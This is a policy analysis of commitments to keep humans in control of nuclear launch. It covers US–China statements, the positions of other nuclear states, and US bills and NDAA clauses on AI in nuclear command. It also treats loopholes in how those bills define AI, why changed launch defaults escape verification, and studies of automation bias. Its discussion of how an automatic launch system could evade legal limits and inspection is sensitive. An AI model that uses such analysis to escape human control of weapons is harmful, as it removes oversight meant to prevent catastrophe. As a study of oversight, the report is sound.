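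The two governments again described the meeting differently. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese readout as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control", and interprets this as echoing the 2024 sentence. The passages it quotes from the American readout concern the dialogue and the incident channel. Xi had also said in Washington that the development of AI should always be under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In 2024 Washington had pressed for language on human control and Beijing had hesitated. By September 2026 China was using such language itself, but about AI in general and without mentioning nuclear weapons.

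The dialogue could take up nuclear questions, but reports of its agenda do not confirm that it will. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expected the channel to deal mainly with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who took part in the same expert dialogue as Jiang, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. That would improve the informing stage by helping a president judge whether an odd signal was an attack, but it would not require a person to act before a launch.

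On 10 or 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a meeting on US–China relations that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

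A nuclear strike is presumably a major military operation, so this understanding would cover the subject of the Lima sentence and much else. It also covers launching, a stage that the 2024 text omits. An AI-based version of Design A would be hard to defend under it, since the system would carry out a major military action autonomously. In other respects the understanding is looser. "Involved" is weaker than "control" and could describe someone who watches the veto window in Design D. In his first remark, Bessent even assumes that AI will make military decisions in which humans then take part. His stated subject is also AI, so it is doubtful whether his remark about "no major military operation" extends to a launcher without it.

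The main weakness is that the understanding has no published text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This fits Bessent's account but does not confirm his details about military operations. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing.

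The accounts of these four meetings neither repeat the 2024 sentence nor report that either government withdrew it. The sentence is best described as still on record, alongside newer and vaguer language about AI. A Chinese or American official who wanted to hold the other side to human control of nuclear use would still have to cite the Lima readouts.

### The other five nuclear powers

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither the 2022 joint paper nor the Lima statement. Their absence does not show what they think about human control, because a government may have its own rule, may have seen no reason to speak, or may have turned down a particular text for reasons unrelated to its subject. China turned down one text in September 2024 and accepted the Lima statement in November, so even a clear refusal of a document is a poor guide to a government's view of human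 control.

Russia has come closest to refusing to make a commitment. It voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and reportedly opposed the AI language at the 2026 treaty conference. The UN vote is weak evidence of refusal, because the three Western powers also voted against the resolution while restating their own promise. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President. This means a human makes the decision, but the doctrine does not specify when. It is therefore compatible with Hoffman's account of Perimeter, in which leaders give permission and duty officers launch later.

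Trump, Xi and Putin could have extended the Lima sentence to Russia when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their joint declaration does not mention human control of launch. Its four points, printed in Romanian in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. On nuclear war, the leaders repeated that nobody can win one and nobody should start one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. It is unclear whether anyone proposed language on human control, so its absence does not show that Russia refused it.

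Pakistan has already accepted language on human control by endorsing the 2024 Blueprint, though it abstained on the UN resolution the following year. The Blueprint does not specify who must maintain that control, so Pakistan could argue that it promised nothing about its own forces.

India also abstained on the resolution. Its government announced in January 2003 that only the civilian political leadership, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, could authorize nuclear retaliation. It also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation but did not publish the details. These chains suggest that India planned for other people to take over if its leaders were killed, rather than for a machine to launch in their place. The 2003 rule requires human authorization but, like the Russian doctrine, does not specify whether leaders could give it in advance.

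Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It could hardly make a promise about how it would decide to use them without admitting that they exist, so the lack of a promise would be almost no evidence about its procedures. Its vote against the UN resolution is ambiguous for the same reason as the Western votes.

In 2022, North Korea published a clause requiring an "automatic" strike, which, taken literally, rules out human control at the moment of launch. Analysts disagree about whether a machine or an obedient officer would carry out the strike, so the clause is not a clear refusal to keep humans in the decision.

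## US legislation: the policy enacted in 2024 and the proposed bans

Since 2023, members of Congress have tried several times to put human control of nuclear launch into law, because a new administration can drop a policy document but can't drop a statute. Congress has enacted one statement of policy, and members have proposed several bans. Nearly all of these texts restrict either artificial intelligence or autonomous weapon systems, so they may not cover a dead-man device.

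### The 2023 bill and what it means to "select" a target

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill would have barred the government from spending money "to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for such a launch. Congress never passed it, though some press pages say that it became law.

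The bill defines "autonomous weapons system" as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does, as a system that selects and engages targets without an operator. It would have fixed that definition on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have avoided the ban by later rewriting its directive. The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

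The mention of time seems to rule out Design A (automatic), because a President who arms it chooses the conditions for a launch without knowing whether or when they will occur. This is like installing a smoke alarm rather than setting an alarm clock, which rings at a time its owner chose. It is less clear whether the mention of time rules out Design D (veto window), since a President who is awake and informed can at least prevent a launch at the set time.

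However, the bill applies this test only to autonomous weapon systems, and it borrows the directive's definition, which has the same problem with preset targets. If staff officers fixed the targets years earlier, Design A selects nothing. The directive also has a separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected but may automate functions such as the "timing of when to fire". If Design A is semi-autonomous, the ban does not apply, even though no human controls when it fires.

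The ban would cover a sophisticated dead-man machine that identified the attacker and chose a war plan to match, because that machine would be selecting targets, but probably not a crude one that fired everything at a fixed list. A crude machine could have carried out a plan like the American orders of 1968, which called for striking China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked.

The bill's wording probably permits a version of Design A with preset targets, because the ban covers only autonomous systems and the bill defines that term explicitly. A supporter could fairly argue that the drafters meant to forbid this version too. The bill lists launching and target selection as separate purposes, which suggests that they wanted to stop a machine from launching even at targets that people had picked. Its title also refers to blocking nuclear launch, and it would be strange for such a law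 to exempt the best-known example of automatic launch.

The bill also bars funding only for *using* such a system. Almost all of the cost of a dead-man machine comes before a war, in design, construction and installation, and the prohibited use might occur only once, when nobody is left to object. Arming and staffing the machine arguably counts as use, but a ban on developing and fielding it would have made that argument unnecessary.

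### Section 1638 and "positive human actions"

Congress took a milder approach in December 2024, when it enacted the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 begins with a finding that AI offers opportunities to strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient, and model how the weapons in the stockpile work. It calls only for "particular care", which leaves the informing stage largely open to AI.

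The section's statement of policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions ...".

An AI version of Design D, which launches if no one intervenes, conflicts with the policy enacted in 2024 more plainly than with any other American text, including the Posture Review, or with the joint statements. A person watching a clock is arguably "involved", but failing to press a button is not the positive action that the policy requires.

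Design A has a slightly better defense, because an officer did turn a switch to arm it. But, as with the Posture Review, a decision to launch is more naturally read as being executed later, when the machine sends the order and no human acts. If a defender says that the President decided only to arm the system, and that the officer executed that decision by hand, then the President never decided to launch, so no one could have executed such a decision. The plural "actions" also suggests more than one turn of a switch.

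The safeguard on validating communications is a separate obstacle. If an AI system composed a launch order itself, as Perimeter was built to do, American crews who matched the codes would mistake its message for the President's. That would seem to undermine the safeguard. Designs B (last crew) and C (sealed orders) do better on both points, because people carry out the launch and the text does not specify when the President must decide.

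The section is legally weak. Its operative verb is "should", although AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarizes it as one that "requires" positive human actions. It attaches no penalty or funding limit, and its heading calls it a "sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. It is also a policy about AI, which it does not define, so a dead-man machine made of relays and a clock would not violate it. However, the wording treats positive human action as a principle that already applied to nuclear weapons, with or without AI, and a Pentagon official who proposed such a machine would at least have to explain to Congress why it departed from that principle.

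President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in June 2026, which almost certainly ended its explicit ban on removing people from nuclear launch. Section 1638 is weaker than that ban, but it remains in force because a memorandum cannot repeal a statute. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, the annual defense law passed after Section 1638, seems to have added little on the subject. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Among the most notable, LawAI lists a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, but neither governs who must act before a nuclear launch.

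### Slotkin's ban on AI in execution

On 17 March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. Its one-line nuclear clause would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon".

The promises in earlier sections are that a human will take part, which leaves room for dispute over whether taking part in advance is enough. Slotkin's clause instead bans the Department from using AI to execute a launch, regardless of what any person did beforehand. An AI version of Design A would violate the clause because the AI sends the launch order, even if the President had armed the system after long and careful thought.

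The clause also has no exceptions. The bill's waiver applies only to its separate limits on autonomous weapons, so a Secretary of Defense who believed that a decapitation strike was coming could not use it to install an AI system to launch nuclear weapons. The Secretary must sign the waiver personally and certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system is no more likely to go wrong than trained human operators doing the same job. A waiver lasts up to a year.

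The weak point of S. 4113 is that the word "execution" does not cover the decision to launch. AI could assess the warning, recommend a strike and draw up the target list, provided that people then carried out the launch. A machine could not lawfully make the decision itself, because only the President may order nuclear use, but that protection comes from outside the bill.

The bill also gives no guidance on whether the clause covers some borderline uses of AI. AI that protects the launch network from hackers could count as something the Department uses "for" execution, and so could AI in a warhead's fuze, since the clause covers detonating as well as launching.

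### Gillibrand's ban and its approval list

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a longer bill, S. 4656, on 2 June 2026. Section 6 of the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* repeats Slotkin's wording on execution and adds that the Department may not use AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The addition covers work that staffs do in peacetime. Using AI to draw up the target lists for a war plan would break the ban even if people made every later decision. The bill also settles the question about hackers by stating that its limits do not prohibit AI for defending weapons systems and military networks against cyber attack.

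Section 3 is difficult to reconcile with section 6 because it describes how to get approval for AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch or detonation, which section 6 forbids. Such AI is first on section 3's list of "high-consequence" uses, which the Department may deploy only after a senior official has confirmed in writing that the Department has completed steps such as realistic testing, legal review, and clear procedures for switching the system off. The Department must also notify Congress 15 days before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after it.

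A Pentagon lawyer seeking flexibility would invoke the rule that every part of a statute should have some effect. If section 6 bans all such uses, the first item in section 3 applies to nothing. The lawyer would therefore argue that Congress must have meant to allow approval of some of these uses, perhaps those in which AI assists and a person confirms each step.

The better reading is that the ban in section 6 takes precedence over section 3. Under section 3, an application "may not be approved" unless it meets the requirements. This makes approval necessary, but approval would not permit a use that section 6 bans. Section 6 also contains detailed exceptions for autonomous weapons but none in its nuclear clause, which suggests the drafters omitted them deliberately. Section 3 might still serve as a backstop if a later Congress repealed the ban. The text leaves some doubt, which the drafters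 could remove by deleting the item from section 3 or by adding "except as prohibited by section 6".

Even the lawyer's reading would not help Design A much, because Section 4 requires every approved high-consequence use to have an accountable human decision-maker with the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or deactivate the system. After contact is lost, nobody has that ability over Design A. The section qualifies this requirement with the words "as appropriate to the application", and the builders would rely on them.

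S. 4656 also addresses the gap that S. 4113 leaves for machines without AI. It forbids the Department to "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapon systems, which it defines without mentioning AI. This ban is much better than the 2023 bill's ban on use, because it applies years before a war. But S. 4656 exempts semi-autonomous systems and copies the directive's definition of them, including "timing of when to fire". A machine that chose only the moment of launch, for missiles with preset targets, could again be exempt.

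The exemption applies only if the Secretary certifies that the system lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that it works within defined limits of time, place and circumstance. If the system cannot complete an engagement within those limits, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. A dead operator cannot give input, so a cautious official would refuse to certify Design A. An official willing to certify it could argue that loss of contact was among the approved circumstances, so the machine was within its limits when it fired.

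### Whether a timer with sensors is artificial intelligence

S. 4113 and S. 4656 both use the definition of AI in section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now 15 U.S.C. 9401. That section defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, AI systems use inputs from machines and humans to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

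Suppose an engineer builds Design A from a radio receiver, a seismic sensor and a timer. The receiver detects when a regular signal from the leadership stops, and the sensor trips when the ground shakes hard enough. If the signal stays off for an hour and the sensor has tripped, a relay sends the launch order.

This device arguably fits the first sentence of the definition. It is a machine, people set its objective, and its "decision" to launch influences a real environment. A household thermostat would fit too, though few people would call it AI. Neither fits the second sentence. The device's seismic sensor perceives something, but the device only compares a number with a threshold, without building a model or inferring anything. The device therefore falls outside both bans on AI if the second sentence states what a system must do to count as AI, but it could be covered if that sentence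 only describes what AI systems typically do. The first reading is more natural because the second sentence would otherwise add nothing to the definition.

Most real devices would fall between the thermostat and modern AI. To keep an earthquake from starting a nuclear war, a designer would need the device to tell earthquakes from nuclear explosions, perhaps by comparing the shapes of the seismic waves and checking them against flashes of light and bursts of radiation. Software that learned to do this from past recordings would be AI under either sentence. A fixed formula that an engineer fitted by hand to the same recordings would be hard to classify, since it is also a kind of model. The bans therefore create a perverse incentive, because they are more likely to cover a dead-man machine the more carefully it checks whether an attack is real.

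Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA gives Congress another definition of AI, which includes any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". This describes Design A fairly well, regardless of its components. If either senator had used this definition, the timer would be much harder to defend.

### The committee's clause in the fiscal 2027 bill

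The proposed ban closest to enactment is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, to which the committee added rules on autonomous weapons and AI in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would bar the military, without exception, from relying on either technology in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". They largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

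Slotkin's clause covers the execution of a launch but not the decision, and the committee's clause does the reverse. AI could therefore transmit a President's order and fire the missiles without violating the committee's clause. An AI version of Design A raises the same dispute as the US–China statement, over whether a machine that judges whether an attack has happened makes part of the decision. The word "initiate" strengthens the case that it does, because arming the machine initiates nothing unless an attack comes.

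The committee's clause is broader than either senator's in one respect. The Arms Control Association describes it as applying to autonomy as well as AI, so it might cover the timer. That depends on whether "autonomy" has its ordinary meaning or the directive's narrower one, which requires the system to select targets.

A dead-man design would also conflict with other requirements in the committee's framework. Systems would have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Design A offers none of these once contact is lost. The framework's general standard is less strict, requiring only that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A President who armed the machine would be responsible for what it did, even without controlling it at the time.

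The first table puts the five questions to each text.

| Text | Which machines? | Which stage? | Must a person act at the time? | Who is bound? | Exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill (never passed) | Autonomous weapon systems, with or without AI | Launching; selecting and engaging targets | Yes, for any machine it covers, since people must control the time | Anyone spending federal money | None |
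| Section 1638 (in force) | AI, undefined | Execution; validating orders | Probably | The executive branch, but only by a "should" | None |
| S. 4113 (proposed) | AI as defined in 2020 | Execution | Not stated; AI may not perform the step | The Department of Defense | None for the nuclear clause |
| S. 4656 (proposed) | AI as defined in 2020; autonomous weapons in a separate clause | Execution; selecting targets | Not stated; AI may not perform the step | The Department of Defense | None in the nuclear clause, but section 3 clouds it |
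| Committee clause (under negotiation) | AI and autonomy | Deciding | Disputed, as with the US–China statement | The Department of Defense | None reported |

The second applies the texts to the four designs. These conclusions are interpretations of the wording, and no court or agency has ruled on them.

| Design | 2023 bill | Section 1638 | S. 4113 and S. 4656 | Committee clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
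| A (automatic) | Forbids if the machine selects targets; probably permits if they are preset | AI version conflicts with the policy; a simple timer is not covered | Forbid an AI version; a simple timer probably escapes | Forbids, unless arming counts as the decision |
| B (last crew) | Permits | Permits | Permit, if people carry out the launch | Permits, if the crew or the President decides |
| C (sealed orders) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
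| D (veto window) | As for Design A, though the power to cancel may count as control | AI version conflicts clearly; a simple timer is not covered | Forbid an AI version; a simple timer probably escapes | Forbids, unless failing to cancel counts as deciding |

### Where the 2027 bill stands

The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate five days later as S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and the result was 50 to 46, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Republican leaders tried again on 27 July to take up the bill, without success. The House voted down the rule for debating its version, H.R. 8800, before passing the bill in July.

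The Senate vote is a poor measure of support for the nuclear clause. Democrats blocked the bill even though their party had written the clause. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight published by Legal 500, attributes the delay to Democratic objections over total defense spending and the conflict with Iran.

Staff from the two chambers began reconciling their bills in September, even though the Senate had not passed one. In mid-November the leaders of the two armed services committees were planning their first meeting on the unresolved items, and Holland & Knight expected no floor action before December. Negotiations were still going on 28 November, when a local newspaper columnist, Huber (2026), wrote *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* Holland & Knight's analysis does not list human control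 of nuclear weapons among the major issues to resolve. The clause may be uncontroversial, or it may just be too small to be noticed.

The nuclear clause could also be dropped when the House and Senate negotiate the final law. Both chambers' bills include a "right to repair", which would make it easier for the military to fix its own equipment, but the chairman of the House committee still doubts that major reforms of this kind will reach the final law, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

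President Trump might not sign the resulting bill. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has said he is unsure whether Trump would. Trump vetoed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 in his first term, but Congress overrode the veto. The law firm Holland & Knight still considers enactment likely.

If the negotiations fail, every pending bill expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027, including S. 4113 and S. 4656. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, but in a Congress where their party controls both chambers.

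### The case for a ban and the case against

In support of the ban, the 2023 bill's findings cite the 2021 AI commission's advice to affirm that only humans can authorize nuclear use, the Posture Review's promise, and the deaths, firestorms, crop failure and climate damage that a large nuclear war would cause. They also state that nuclear weapon systems outside meaningful human control cannot properly comply with the law of war, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

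The legal claim is weaker than it looks, because a crew that fires hundreds of missiles under a fixed plan is no better at distinguishing military from civilian targets than a machine carrying out the same plan. Human control helps mainly before and after the missiles are fired, when someone can notice that a warning is false or that the enemy wants to stop. Supporters have a stronger argument in what happened to Biden's ban, which probably lasted only about 20 months and may have been dropped without anyone objecting to that rule in particular.

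Slotkin's bill opens by declaring that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to stay ahead, and it cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This gives senators who favor military AI a political argument for supporting the nuclear ban as a narrow exception. The approach may have helped, since the Republican majority accepted a similar clause from Reed and Coons in a framework that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

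The practical objection to a ban is that it isn't needed. Jake Sullivan said in 2024 that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. If that is right, Congress would be prohibiting something nobody plans to do. A ban might also make the launch network less secure, because a program manager who could not tell whether software for protecting launch communications was "for the execution of launching" might leave it out. Gillibrand's exception for cyber defense largely meets this concern, and Slotkin's bill could include the same exception. And if nobody plans to do what the ban prohibits, the ban would have little downside.

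The constitutional objection is more serious. Article II makes the President commander in chief, and opponents can argue that Congress cannot dictate how a President's military orders are carried out, least of all in a nuclear war. Blair thought the question debatable when it concerned the chain of command.

Supporters can point to Article I, which gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to make rules for governing the armed forces. Congress has long used these powers to decide which weapons the country has. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) itself prohibits reducing the number of intercontinental ballistic missiles, a choice that a President might want to make differently. An opponent would answer that Congress's power over the size of the force does not extend to command over its use. The bans on AI involve both, because they restrict equipment, as a limit on missile numbers does,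 but also govern the moment of launch.

Under any of these texts, a President who is alive and in contact could still order any strike that is possible today, with people to carry it out. A President could also still leave sealed orders or authorize generals in advance. The President would lose only the ability to have a machine launch without any surviving person's help. That is a weak basis for an objection about the commander in chief's powers, particularly because the President may already be dead when a Design A system launches.

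One can also argue, against this objection, that a ban protects the President's authority. When a President dies, the successor immediately becomes commander in chief. If Design A then launches on the dead President's instructions, it overrides the new President. The argument fails only if the attack has killed everyone in the line of succession, which is the case that the builders of a dead-man machine have in mind.

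The 2023 bill would have denied funding, and Blair considered the budget the more reliable means of influence. S. 4113 and S. 4656 would instead forbid conduct directly, which leaves them more exposed to a constitutional challenge. No court has ruled on a ban of this kind. A court would usually start with the 1952 steel seizure case, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress.

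A President can resist a statutory limit without going to court. Presidents of both parties have signed defense bills while declaring that they would not treat certain provisions as limits on their powers as commander in chief. Trump could make the same declaration about the nuclear clause when signing the 2027 act. The clause would remain law, but Pentagon officials would know that the President considered it advisory.

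## How to tell whether a commitment is being kept

A government could break any of these commitments without outsiders noticing. Checking a commitment means finding out whether the launch procedure requires a person to act, so that nothing launches if everybody stays silent, and whether that person really decides or only approves what a machine has recommended. Almost no public evidence describes the procedures themselves. There is more evidence on how people handle a machine's advice, but few of the experiments used soldiers and most had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

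### Why a changed default leaves no trace

If the Pentagon set its war room computers to send a valid launch order whenever the President failed to answer an attack warning by a deadline, that would be a partial version of Design D (veto window). The satellites, codes and missiles would stay the same, so foreign satellite photos would show no change at the silos. Even the launch crews might not notice, because they check only whether the codes match.

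Arms control inspectors have usually counted objects, such as missiles and silos. A default is a setting in secret software or a line in a secret manual, and officials can change it back before an inspection. Design A (automatic) is even harder to detect because it stays switched off until a crisis. In peacetime, an inspector visiting the bunker of either Design A or Design B (last crew) would find idle equipment with people sitting beside it. Even the tracked rehearsal of Perimeter in 1984 did not reveal the crew's role.

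The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over nuclear weapons. Governments also have a reason to mislead each other about this. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people are less able to stop it from being carried out. A government might therefore hint at an automatic system that it doesn't have, so hints like Medvedev's in 2025 are poor evidence of such a system.

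### What each kind of check could show

Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings. They would learn more by asking whether any launch order would go out if nobody at any post responded after the first warning than by asking whether there is a human in the loop. Auditors could go further by reading the procedures and test records themselves. S. 4656 would add written approvals and notices to Congress, but only for AI. The public would have to trust legislators, who are not free to repeat what they heard in the briefings.

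An independent review would give people outside the chain of command enough access to trace every step from warning to launch. They could run the software with no human input and see where it stopped. They might first have to write a standard to judge it by, because participants at a 2025 workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to bring more AI into nuclear command and control (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). A review also describes the system on only one date, so to remain useful it would have to establish who is allowed to change a default and whether each change is recorded.

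An exercise can test whether a system would launch if its commanders stopped responding. The organizers could cut the links to the other command centers, tell the officer playing the President not to answer, and wait. If a simulated launch order went out, the observers would have proof that the system can launch without a reply. If none went out, they would know only how the system behaved that day, in the mode its operators had chosen. If the observers were foreign, the host would pick the scenario and could leave a wartime mode switched off.

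Governments could also exchange descriptions of their procedures. For now they mostly have each other's public statements, which the Arms Control Association has collected. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form. The seven include Russia, India and Pakistan, which have made their own statements outside the joint texts.

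These statements are too general to check. Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. That would be true of Perimeter if Hoffman's account of the duty officers is right. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", but leaders who arm a dead-man system have authorized its launch. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control", but he didn't specify when anyone must make them.

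Russia has also opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, since inspectors cannot verify an undefined standard, though it is also convenient for a country with a system like Perimeter. Exchanging actual procedures would help clear up honest misunderstandings, but would do less against a government that lied, unless someone who had worked on the system talked, as Perimeter's designers did to Blair.

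Published proposals deal mainly with how a government should check itself. The Federation of American Scientists wants a framework for assessing the risks of each use of AI in nuclear command. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) calls for Congress to write human oversight into law. Neither proposal would let one nuclear power inspect another's launch software, and it is hard to see how any proposal could. Inspectors would need proof that the code they were shown was the code in use, and the host would fear that they could learn from it how to block a launch. At present, a determined Congress could find out a good deal about the American default, but Moscow or Beijing could find out very little.

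### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning system also helps show what the person required by these commitments contributes. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for Oko, the Soviet satellite network that watched for missile launches. The month was tense, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

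An alarm reported that the United States had launched a missile, and further reports brought the count to five. According to Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. He judged the alarm false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage large enough to cripple the country, which five missiles could not do. He also distrusted the satellites. He considered the ground radars more reliable, and they would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but they showed nothing unusual.

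Petrov, who is often described as the man who prevented a nuclear war, could neither order a launch nor stop one. His job was to inform the people who could. Pavel Podvig argues that several safeguards remained after him. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking whether an alarm was real. The top leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. In Podvig's account, the leadership would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which a false alarm would not have produced.

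Blair's account is less reassuring, because he holds that the Soviet Union had also adopted launch on warning, in which case its leaders might have fired before any missile was due to land. Nobody can know what they would have done that night. Either way, Petrov's judgment made a catastrophe less likely, though how much less depends on how far one trusts the officials above him.

Of the four designs, only Design D would have reacted to a false satellite report, by starting its clock. Petrov's doubts would then have helped only if he or someone he convinced had the power to cancel and used it in time.

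Petrov also had two advantages that a future officer may lack. He knew roughly what a real attack would look like, and he could compare the satellite data with a separate kind of sensor. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single figure and shown him a 90 percent probability of attack, he would still have been in the loop, but he could not have seen that the two sources disagreed.

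### How readily soldiers accept a machine's advice

One case cannot show how often people would overrule a machine that was wrong. People can rely too much on a machine, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its advice without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or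 still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues measured the two tendencies in the easier trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups made the opposite error much more often, keeping a wrong answer after correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and familiarity with AI.

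This is encouraging, though the comparison makes the cadets look somewhat better than it should. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, and people who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for skill, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. Another result is more worrying for nuclear command. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers almost twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested, which is how any warning system that reaches a nuclear command post will be described.

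"Black Box Warfare", a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets to test how it affected strike decisions. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants became less averse when the system explained its recommendations.

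Behavior in the field may be different. A reader's comment under the same post quotes the Israeli paper on reports that operators in Gaza approved some of an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the errors reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, anyone checking whether people really decide has to examine the rules those people work under as well as their psychology. An officer ordered to accept every assessment above a certain confidence level contributes as little to the decision as one who accepts them out of bias.

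Both experiments are evidence against the fear that soldiers will simply do what a machine recommends. But too much distrust could also start a war, if software correctly identified an alarm as false and the officers refused to believe it. Kahn and colleagues cite a case of such distrust from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

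Neither study comes close to the conditions of a nuclear alert. The cadets were students who earned a little course credit and faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A filter that discards the track of a real missile would cause that kind of error. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Nuclear warning systems rarely raise alarms and are usually right, so officers may learn to trust them most just before a rare failure.

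### Language models in nuclear war games

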